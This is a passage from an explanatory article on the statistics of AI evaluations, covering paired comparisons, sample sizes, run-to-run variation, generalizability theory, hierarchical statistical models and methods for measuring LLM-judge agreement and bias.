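Suppose the company tests two agents on the same 1,000 faults, and they score 70% and 73%, with standard errors of 1.45 and 1.40 points. If the engineer knows only the two totals, she calculates the standard error of the difference as √(1.45² + 1.40²), or about 2.0 points. The 3-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so it could easily be luck.

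But both agents faced the same faults, so neither can have had an easier set. The paired formula takes this into account:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' item scores, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, so the lead is about 2.1 standard errors. Both agents repaired 613 faults and both failed on 183. The higher-scoring agent alone repaired 117, and the other alone repaired 87. The 796 faults on which they had the same result give no evidence about which agent is better, and a split of 117 to 87 on the rest is somewhat unlikely to be chance.

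A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Anthropic found values between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular evaluations. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance per item is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance for one model. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5.

Averaging repeated attempts helps more in a paired comparison than for a single score, because pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between items and so leaves prediction noise as a larger share of the error. For HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 items, Wang calculates that two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for significance without pairing or averaging, by 8 with either one alone, and by 2 to 4 with both. The gain is largest for similar models. For two training runs that started from the same model, the data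 part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the prediction part, so averaging 36 attempts would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its size.

Pairing requires results for every item, but many publications give only totals. It also produces an error for each pair of models rather than for each model, so a leaderboard can't show it as a single error bar beside each name.

### How many items does a difference need?

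Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the data variance of the difference between the models. The σ² terms are the models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per item. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

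In Miller's example, the two models have no prediction noise, their item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 items, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. But the calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, which should be 1/12. Each model's variance is 1/12, so with a correlation of 0.5 the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12. The correct number of items is about 730.

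The advice is still too optimistic for most evaluations of agents, because agents have prediction noise. If each model has a prediction variance of 1/6 and makes one attempt per item, the number of items needed rises to about 3,600. Real models agree with each other more than the models in this example, and Wang's rule of thumb gives about 1,800 items for agents that score around 70%. With the company's 100 faults and one attempt each, the engineer could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

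### When there are only a few items

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many evaluations are too small for this approximation to hold. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, so scores by category are based on tiny samples.

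They tested the intervals on simulated data, where they knew the true pass rates. They drew 100 of these rates at random, generated 200 sets of results for each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues describe the shortfall as "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for 100 items. The engineer's interval would miss the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which would be acceptable for most decisions. The interval can miss much more often with smaller samples or extreme scores. If a model with a true pass rate of 90% is tested on ten items, it has a 35% chance of passing all ten. The formula then gives an interval of 100% ± 0, which excludes the true rate.

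Better intervals are easy to compute. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely and updates on the results. Both contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time, even in small samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. For the engineer's 70 out of 100, Wilson's method gives 60% to 78%, hardly different from the earlier 61% to 79%. The choice matters more for comparisons and grouped items, where only the Bayesian method, with a model suited to the data, did well at all sample sizes.

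Safety evaluations often produce the extreme scores for which the ordinary formula fails. Suppose a developer gives a model 20 attempts at a dangerous task and none succeeds. The ordinary formula gives an interval of 0% ± 0, which is too narrow. A better method finds the highest true success rate at which 20 straight failures would still be plausible. A model with success rate p fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)^20, which equals 5% when p is about 14%. So with one-sided 95% confidence, the developer can exclude only rates above about 14%. At that rate, ten attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success. The developer would need 299 attempts without a success to bring the limit below 1%.

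If all 20 attempts were at one task, the 14% limit applies to that task, and the developer has learned little about others. If each attempt was at a different task, the limit applies to the average over tasks of that kind, and the rate on some of them could be much higher.

### Identical settings, different results

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models this way in 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in batch size (how many requests the system handles at once). Across the set-ups, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME'24, a short mathematics competition, and 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500.

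The cause is rounding. Computers usually run language models with 16-bit numbers, which are so coarse that 1.00012 becomes 1. This rounding means that the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the sum, and the order depends on the hardware and the batch. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "know" was less likely than "have" by 0.01 percentage points. The rest of the answer then followed from a different word. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead, the variation almost disappeared.

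*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, adds that rounding only partly explains why results differ between runs. The same batch of requests can give the same result every time. But a commercial server combines requests from many users, so an evaluator's request lands in a different batch on each run. An outside evaluator who rents access to a model can't control who else is using it.

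Two runs of an agent have more opportunities to diverge because agents take many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of one agent on a bug in Django, a web framework. The model wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run went to a specific file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across the study, runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

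As a result, an agent may be able to do much more than it does reliably. One of these agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Later work has found similar gaps with newer models. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times, and the share of tasks solved at least once was 15 to 19 points above the single-run rate. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expenses task, but one of them could not repeat it.

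Averages over many tasks vary less between runs than results on single tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated one coding agent five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, although on 16 of the 32 test cases the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. The agent that scored 34.4% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a single run on 500 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and subtracting the variances leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 runs would therefore reduce the run-to-run part to 0.25 points but wouldn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of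 tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on the spread between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each agent on a single coding task. These runs measure in detail how much each agent varies, but they can't show which agent would do better on a second task.

### Machines and time limits

In the Terminal-Bench experiment that found a 6-point gap between tight and unlimited resources, Anthropic traced part of the problem to brief peaks in memory use. Its system shut down any task that exceeded its memory limit, even for a moment. Under the tight limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without limits. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving agents five times as much raised the score by only 1.5 points.

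A memory limit can lower one model's score without affecting another's. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science software, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. Pairing can't cancel this error, because the two models don't share it.

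Time limits can have similar effects. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, though Anthropic did not measure this. If the engineer ran all 100 faults on a busy afternoon, slow responses could push the agent past its time limit on many of them. The results would no longer be independent, and no calculation based on that afternoon alone would reveal the problem. Anthropic recommends running an evaluation at several times of day and on several days.

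Anthropic adds that these effects come on top of the ordinary confidence interval, which it puts at 1 to 2 points. That interval is probably too narrow. An interval of ±2 points requires roughly 2,000 independent results, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks. Most of those results would have to be repeated attempts at the same tasks, which Miller warns against counting as independent.

### Outside the interval

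A confidence interval covers only what varied, or what the analyst assumed to vary, in the calculation. The engineer's ±9 points allow for other faults from the same records and for luck in the agent's attempts, but not for another prompt or another judge, since she used one of each. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of work on these problems, lists LLM judges as a significant source of uncertainty.

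The interval also applies only to the population from which the items came. The engineer knows her population because she drew the items from the company's own records. If the company starts writing a different kind of software next year, the interval won't apply to that software. Most benchmarks, however, use items that people chose or wrote instead of drawing them at random. Their population is whatever else the same people might have chosen or written in the same way, which may not closely resemble the work users have in mind.

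The interval also doesn't account for systematic error, such as the six badly described items that kept the score at 70% instead of 76%. The interval from 61% to 79% contains 76% only because it is so wide. With 10,000 faults and the same share of bad descriptions, it would run from 69% to 71% and exclude 76%.

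## Which parts of the testing procedure produce the error?

The engineer's ±9 points combine some sources of error and omit others, so they don't help her much in deciding what to repair. She needs a separate figure for each source. Psychologists have a method for this called generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. In this theory, a score is one of many that the same model could have received with other items, graders, prompts or runs. These conditions are called facets, and the aim is to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each.

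The method needs results from several models. Suppose the company runs ten models once on each of its 100 faults, producing a table of 1,000 passes and fails. The entries differ for four reasons. Some models are better than others, which is what the company wants to measure. Some faults are harder than others for every model. A model may also do better or worse on a particular fault than its general ability and the fault's difficulty would suggest, perhaps because it memorised the repair during training. This effect is called the model-by-item interaction. The remaining variation, called the residual, is luck, since a model that can repair a fault half the time will still either pass or fail on any one attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variances from these four sources add up exactly to the total variance of the entries.

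### Ten models and 100 faults

The engineer can estimate these parts in a spreadsheet from three numbers called mean squares. For the models, she calculates the variance of the ten model pass rates and multiplies it by 100, the number of items. For the items, she calculates the variance of the 100 item pass rates and multiplies it by 10, the number of models. For the remainder, she takes each of the 1,000 entries, subtracts its model's pass rate and its item's pass rate, and adds back the overall pass rate. She then squares the results, adds them up and divides the sum by 891, which is (10 − 1) × (100 − 1).

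Suppose the mean squares are 2.2 for models, 1.1 for items and 0.1 for the remainder. The variance of the ten pass rates is then 2.2/100, or 0.022. But the pass rates would differ a little even if all the models were equally good, because each is an average of 100 results that contain interaction and luck. That accounts for 0.1/100, or 0.001, and the engineer has to subtract it. The same reasoning applies to the items:

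models: (2.2 − 0.1) / 100 = 0.021

items: (1.1 − 0.1) / 10 = 0.1

remainder: 0.1

The total is 0.221, so differences between models make up about 10% of the variation in single answers, and items and the remainder about 45% each. One answer therefore reveals very little about a model. A score from 100 items is far better, because averaging divides the remainder by 100 and leaves the differences between models as they were. The reliability of the score for ranking the models is

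0.021 / (0.021 + 0.1/100) = 0.95

This figure is itself uncertain, because ten models are a small sample for estimating how much models differ. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve, the data are compatible with a reliability from about 0.90 to 0.99.

### The right order at the wrong level

The item variance of 0.1 is missing from that formula. All ten models faced the same 100 faults, so if the faults happened to be easy, every score went up and the order stayed the same. The item variance does matter if the company wants to know what share of all such faults a model can repair. The reliability for that purpose is

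0.021 / (0.021 + 0.1/100 + 0.1/100) = 0.91

The difference between 0.95 and 0.91 is more noticeable in points. The standard error is 3.2 points for a model's standing relative to the others and 4.5 points for its level. The 4.5 is almost the same as the 4.6 points the engineer got from the simple formula for her single agent. Half of the error variance in a model's level comes from item difficulty. All the models share that difficulty, which is also why pairing works. The item scores of two average models in this table would correlate at 0.5.

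A decision about a threshold depends on the model's absolute pass rate. Suppose the safeguards apply at pass rates of 75% and above, and a model's true pass rate is 73%. A random set of 100 faults is typically about 3 points easier or harder than the average set, so an easy set alone could raise the model's measured pass rate to 76%. The evaluator therefore needs the second reliability coefficient, and preferably also the 4.5-point error used to calculate it, because both coefficients also depend on which other models are in the table.

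The gap can be much wider in real data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated both kinds of reliability for nine agent benchmarks and found the scores substantially less reliable than the rankings on all nine.

### Luck or a real weakness?

The remainder of 0.1 combines the model-by-item interaction with luck, and no calculation on this table can separate them. If a model fails to repair a fault that it would be expected to repair, it may be unable to repair that kind of fault, or it may succeed nine times out of ten and have had a bad attempt, and the table shows a fail in both cases.

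The engineer can separate luck from interaction by running each model several times on each fault. Variation between runs of the same model on the same fault is luck. She can then average the runs and subtract the luck left in the averages from the remainder, which leaves the interaction. If luck accounts for 0.06 of the 0.1, five runs per fault would cut the remainder to 0.04 + 0.06/5, or 0.052, and raise the reliability of the ranking from 0.95 to 0.98. If the whole 0.1 were interaction, the extra runs would not improve the reliability. Wang's "data noise" from the previous section covers both item difficulty and interaction, because one model's results can't distinguish faults that are hard for every model from faults that are hard only for that one.

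Random variation between identical runs can be the largest source of error. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 agent configurations five times each, and this variation made up about 54% of the score variance among genuine attempts. Configurations with high scores varied less, so a single estimate of run-to-run variation would be too high for the best agents and too low for the weak ones. The study also compared five aspects of the configuration. On every task, the amount of information the agent received about the task had a larger effect than the choice of model.

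The interaction also seems to be larger for agents than in the company's invented table. *Deployment Decision Reliability* (2026) attributes less than 3% of the variance to the agent and between 7% and 23% to the agent-by-task interaction. If those shares were 2% and 20%, a score averaged over ten tasks would contain as much agent-by-task variance as agent variance, so its reliability could not exceed 0.5 even if luck added no error.

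### Judges, prompts and harnesses

Graders and prompts enter the analysis in the same way as items. Using several graders adds a third dimension to the table and raises the number of variance components from three to seven: one for each facet, one for each pair of facets, and one for all three together. The last again can't be separated from random error unless someone repeats the grading. Adding prompts as a fourth dimension would bring the number to 15.

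The components for judges affect the results in different ways. One judge may be more lenient than another towards every model, as at Meta, which changes the level of the scores but not the ranking. A judge may also favour particular models, such as those from its own developer, and that can change the ranking. Or it may be strict about particular items, perhaps because it accepts only one way of repairing them. Similarly, a clearer prompt that helps every model equally doesn't affect the ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can change it.

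An evaluation with only one judge overstates its reliability because it can't separate the judge's favouritism from real differences between models. The favouritism raises some models' scores on item after item, so the engineer's calculation counts it as a difference between models. Suppose that 0.006 of the 0.021 she attributed to such differences came from the judge's preferences. Her table would look the same, and she would still calculate a reliability of 0.95. But if she used the ranking to predict how the models would rank with judges in general, its reliability would be only 0.015/(0.015 + 0.006 + 0.001), or 0.68.

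Harnesses raise the same problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed about 31,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all the runs came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 13 harnesses and 54 models (counting the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models). On those nine benchmarks, reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves regardless of harness.

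Both sets of figures can be right, because when a model does well in one harness and poorly in another, the difference is signal in a ranking of agents and noise in a ranking of models. A company that will use an agent exactly as tested can rely on the agent ranking, but a reader who wants to know which developer has the better model needs the model ranking.

Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, has the lowest reliability for ranking models, at 0.148. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise it only to 0.153, because almost all of the error comes from the way models and harnesses combine, and adding tasks doesn't reduce that error.

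Harnesses also influence which tasks a system solves. Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that results on individual tasks depend more on the harness than on the model. Two harnesses could therefore have the same overall score but solve rather different tasks.

The exact values are less reliable than the general pattern. Each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three harnesses, and many models ran in just one of them. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models and two harnesses yielded 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both. One model provides little evidence about how harnesses change the order of models, and the intervals are suitably wide. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between two harnesses' rankings of the models at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.58.

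### Models that solve nearly everything

A reliability of 0.95 describes the ten models as a group, and it may be far too high for the best of them. Suppose one model fails to repair one fault in 100 and another fails to repair one in 1,000. The company would care about the difference, because the first model would have ten times as many failed repairs. But on a test of 100 faults, the first model has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 90% chance, so both score 100% about a third of the time.

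The ordinary standard error hides this problem. At a pass rate of 99% on 100 items it is only 1 point, so the score looks very precise, but near the top, differences in ability barely change the score. Statisticians therefore often measure ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On this scale 50% is 0, 91% is about 2.3, 99% is about 4.6 and 99.9% is about 6.9, so the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%.

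Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular ability:

reliability = 1 − 1 / (I × variance of ability)

Here I is the test information, the sum of p × (1 − p) over all items, where p is the chance that a model of that ability passes the item. An item that the model passes half the time adds 0.25, and one it passes 99% of the time adds about 0.01. With 100 equally difficult items and an ability variance of 1, reliability is 0.96 for a model that passes half of them, 0.89 for one that passes 90%, 0.79 at 95%, and about zero at 99%.

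The overall coefficient can stay high throughout, because a leaderboard with many weak and middling models separates those very well, but its readers mostly want to know about the few at the top. The formula is symmetrical, so an evaluation also separates models poorly when they fail nearly every item. If all current models score close to zero on an evaluation of a dangerous capability, we can tell little from their scores about which is nearest to having it.

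### Four thousand models on one leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied the same theory to more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where anyone could submit an openly available model. Their variance analysis used one score per model for each of six benchmarks, so it could not separate the effects of items or runs. The facets were the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it, and the "deployment" category, which mainly records what kind of further training the model had.

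| Source | Share of score variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Deployment category | 2% |
| Interactions between these | 27% |
| Residual | 15% |

The benchmark explains 43% of the variation, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others, and this doesn't affect the ranking of models that were all tested on the same six benchmarks. The contributor explains 9%, which is surprising because it is more than architecture and deployment category combined. The contributor's name stands in for much that the leaderboard did not record, such as training data and tuning methods, so this 9% isn't random noise. Someone comparing architectures would count it as error, though it is useful to someone comparing training methods.

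These shares are rough because many submissions were modified or merged versions of a few base models, and most combinations of the four facets never occurred. The study relies only on their broad order, with benchmark first, then contributor, architecture and deployment.

Its second result concerns scaling laws, which describe how performance rises with a model's size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues fitted a line relating scores to the logarithm of size and let its slope differ between benchmarks, contributors and the other groups. They then divided the square of the average slope by the sum of that square and the total variance of the group slopes. The ratio was 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes between groups was almost as large as the average slope. A developer who used the average to predict the gain from a larger model could easily be far off.

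They repeated the exercise with a latent ability, which a statistical model infers from the pattern of right and wrong answers because nobody can observe it directly. For the general ability behind all six benchmarks, the corresponding figure was 0.97. According to a footnote in the paper, this figure is not directly interchangeable with the earlier 0.53, so the two don't show that the latent version is nearly twice as reliable. The 0.53 measures how much the slope varies between groups, while the 0.97 measures how stable the slope is after adjusting for contributor and deployment. That adjustment removes some of what lowers the first figure.

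The adjusted ranking was similar to the original overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group, which shows how much the top positions depend on the scoring method. The change is partly due to what the two rankings measure. The leaderboard also rewarded skills specific to one benchmark, while the adjusted ranking counted only general ability, so the models that dropped out of the top 1% had not necessarily been lucky.

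### What a statistical model adds to an average

Two government bodies have proposed that evaluators routinely fit statistical models to their results. In the United States, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, developed the framework described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Both papers use the same family of statistical models, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are a sum of effects such as the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty.

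NIST's report begins by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Most evaluators don't state which one they are measuring. The estimate is the same for both, but the error differs. In the company's table, if luck accounts for 0.06 of the remainder, the standard error is √(0.06/100), or 2.4 points, for these 100 faults, compared with 4.5 points for faults of this kind in general. The usual formula suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

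Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. "Mixed" means that some effects are fixed quantities while others, usually the question difficulties, are random draws from a population. The analyst typically assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and that the effects add up. With these assumptions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from averages of the same data. If the assumptions are wrong, the narrower intervals may be wrong too, though there are some ways to check the assumptions using the fitted model.

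The statistical models also provide information that an average can't. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is logically valid). Their results varied more from question to question on the penguin problems, and more between repeated runs of the same question on the fallacies. Extra questions would therefore help more with the penguin problems and extra runs more with the fallacies, but an evaluator who saw only the two averages would have no reason to treat the tasks differently.

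The analysis also estimates each question's difficulty. For GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong. If a question turns out far harder than its neighbours, its answer key is also worth checking.

HiBayES adds two things to this approach. One is partial pooling. Suppose the company's agent repairs about 70% of faults overall, and all four of the faults from one small program. A plain average gives an implausible 100% for that program. If programs typically differ by 10 points, a partially pooled estimate is roughly 75%, because four results are weak evidence and the estimate also uses results from the other programs. If the agent had repaired 100 out of 100 faults from that program, the estimate would be about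 95%. The method assumes that the programs are similar enough for results on one to help predict results on another. If this program really is unusually easy to repair, the pooled estimate will be too low until more results come in.

The other addition is Bayesian inference. The analyst states in advance which values are plausible, called a prior, and then uses the data to calculate a probability for every possible value. Luettgau and colleagues consider a model that scores 24.9% or 25.1% when the threshold is 25%. These results are practically the same, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. For the engineer's 70 passes out of 100 and a threshold of 75%, with all rates equally plausible beforehand, that probability is about 12%. The developer can decide in advance what probability is high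 enough to trigger safeguards.

In the main example in HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. An average over all items gives about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning items. The HiBayES estimate lies halfway between the two domains' percentages. That seems more sensible, but it reflects a decision to weight coding and reasoning equally, which anyone can do by averaging the two percentages. The statistical model adds an interval around the estimate.

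The example also shows how much the results can depend on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative, but the one for differences between domains has a scale of 0.1 log-odds, and the two domains were about 1.8 apart. Thousands of items provide enough data to outweigh this prior, but with 20 items in each domain, it would shrink the estimated gap from 37 points to a few. The framework is supposed to help most with small samples, so this is a serious weakness in the example, though not in the method. The paper recommends checking what a prior implies before using it, and that check should reveal the problem.

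Their rule for declaring two models equivalent, that one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, is harder to defend. If one model has an interval from 60% to 62% and another, tested on a handful of items, has one from 30% to 90%, they would count as equivalent, even though the evaluator has learned only that the second model needs more testing. Estimating the probability that the difference between the models is smaller than, say, 3 points would avoid this.

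*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study using the same software, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates made by resampling whole groups of results. That is useful when every run costs money. But a prior makes an estimate steadier even if the prior is wrong, so stability alone doesn't show that the Bayesian estimates were closer to the truth.

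## How are errors found that repeat on every run?

The six badly described faults in the company's evaluation lower the agent's score by 6 points on every run, and a variance analysis would count them as difficult items. Repetition and variance analysis both compare results that differ, but this error is the same in every result. The engineer has to change something she has so far held fixed to find it, or use information from outside the evaluation, such as a programmer's opinion of the patches. Errors that repeat on every run may lie in the grader, the tasks, or the step from a score to a claim about what the agent can do.

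### When 90% agreement is mostly luck

The usual check on an LLM judge is to have people grade some of the same answers and count how often the verdicts match. The count can be high for a bad reason. Suppose next year's agent is so good that programmers pass 94 of its 100 patches. The judge also passes 94, but not the same ones:

| | Programmers pass | Programmers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 89 | 5 |
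| Judge fails | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 patches. But if the judge had picked its 94 passes at random, it would have agreed with the programmers almost as often. The expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 for passes plus 0.06 × 0.06 for fails, or 0.8872. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieve:

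κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge caught only one of the six bad patches, so 0.11 describes its performance better than the 90% agreement does. If the judge and the programmers had each passed half of the patches, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

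Kappa therefore depends on the mix of patches as well as on the judge, much as a reliability coefficient depends on which models are tested. Kappa also doesn't distinguish a wrong pass from a wrong fail. The engineer learns more from the table, which shows both error rates.

She can't get those rates from the judge's consistency. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that errors which occur in clusters can even raise *Cronbach's alpha*, the coefficient based on agreement between items. If a judge wrongly marks a patch down on every line of a checklist, the lines agree with each other very well.

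### Stable judges with a bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 LLM judges from nine developers choose the better of two answers. They used three public sets of graded answers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself when it repeats the same comparisons. They also measured position bias, which is a preference for the answer shown first or for the one shown second. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that responded only to the content would choose each position exactly half the time.

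Two judges were very consistent but clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position 62.5% of the time. The study measures position bias as the distance from an even split, which was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other 19 judges were below 0.10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 0.002.

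Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox, but it is what one should expect. Repeating a comparison in the same order repeats the bias along with everything else. Reversing the order exposes it, and averaging over both orders cancels it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) takes this further by separating a judge that prefers the same answer in both orders from one that prefers the same position, and from one that commits to a winner in only one of the orders. It also compares pairs that contain a real difference with pairs that don't. (Dark current is the signal that a light sensor produces when there is no light.)

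The study's other main result needs more caution. On MT-Bench, where people picked the better answer or called a tie, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. At that level, the 85% agreement of the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would give a kappa of 0.77, but the study reports 0.51. The 85% leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement on all comparisons, and much of the gap comes from ties rather than chance. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge's gap was only 6 points, close to what the chance correction predicts.

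A judge's good result on one set of answers is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. Part of that drop in rank reflects how close the judges were on MT-Bench, where all 21 scored between 0.38 and 0.51. But Llama's kappa also fell from 0.47 to 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The engineer therefore needs to test her judge on patches like her own.

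Norman and colleagues found little sign of the widely reported bias toward longer answers. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the judge's choice and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. The study used one set of instructions and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so other instructions might bring the bias back.

Human labels are an imperfect standard for all of these checks. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges that were blind to the quality the labels were supposed to record still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. Evidently, a judge can match many labels by relying on some other feature of the answers. The engineer can guard against this by editing patches herself. She renames the variables in a correct patch and checks that the verdict stays the same. She then reverses a condition in the original patch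 so that the fault returns, and checks that the verdict changes. She knows the right verdicts because she made the edits, but the test covers only the kinds of mistake she thinks to introduce.

### Estimating the bias during the evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute has a method that measures a judge's bias with the same data that answer the evaluator's own question. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe it for "autograders", their word for LLM judges. Suppose the company wants to choose between agents A and B. Both attempt the same 50 faults, and a programmer and the judge each mark all 100 patches. Here are the programmer's average marks and two possible results for the judge:

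| Grader | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Judge, equally strict | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Judge, with a favourite | 78 | 62 | 70 |

The simplest version of the method treats each mark as the sum of an overall average, a grader effect and an agent effect. When the judge is equally strict with each agent, the graders differ by 6 marks and agent A leads by 8, so the company can buy agent A and correct the judge later.

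The judge with a favourite has the same average, so the grader effect is again 6 marks. But it puts A ahead by 16 marks, and the simple analysis would average this with the programmer's 8 to give a lead of 12. The analysis therefore needs a term for each combination of grader and agent, which shows that the judge gives A 2 marks fewer than the programmer does, and B 10 fewer. If A and the judge come from the same developer, the obvious suspicion is self-preference, a tendency of judges to favour the output of their own model family. A second judge from B's developer would help to test this, because it should favour B.

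The method can then include more graders, individual items and answer length. With several programmers and several judges, it estimates an average for each group and how far each grader is from that average. Partial pooling improves the estimates for colleagues who graded only a few patches. Terms that combine grader and item show whether the judge is strict about particular faults. Each effect has an interval estimate, so the engineer can see when she has too few grades to tell.

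Dubois and colleagues treat each mark as a range on a hidden continuous scale and estimate where the boundaries between marks lie, because the step from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale may be larger than the step from 9 to 10. The estimated effects are in units of the hidden scale, which mean little by themselves. To see how much the bias changes the marks, the engineer would have the fitted model generate marks with and without it.

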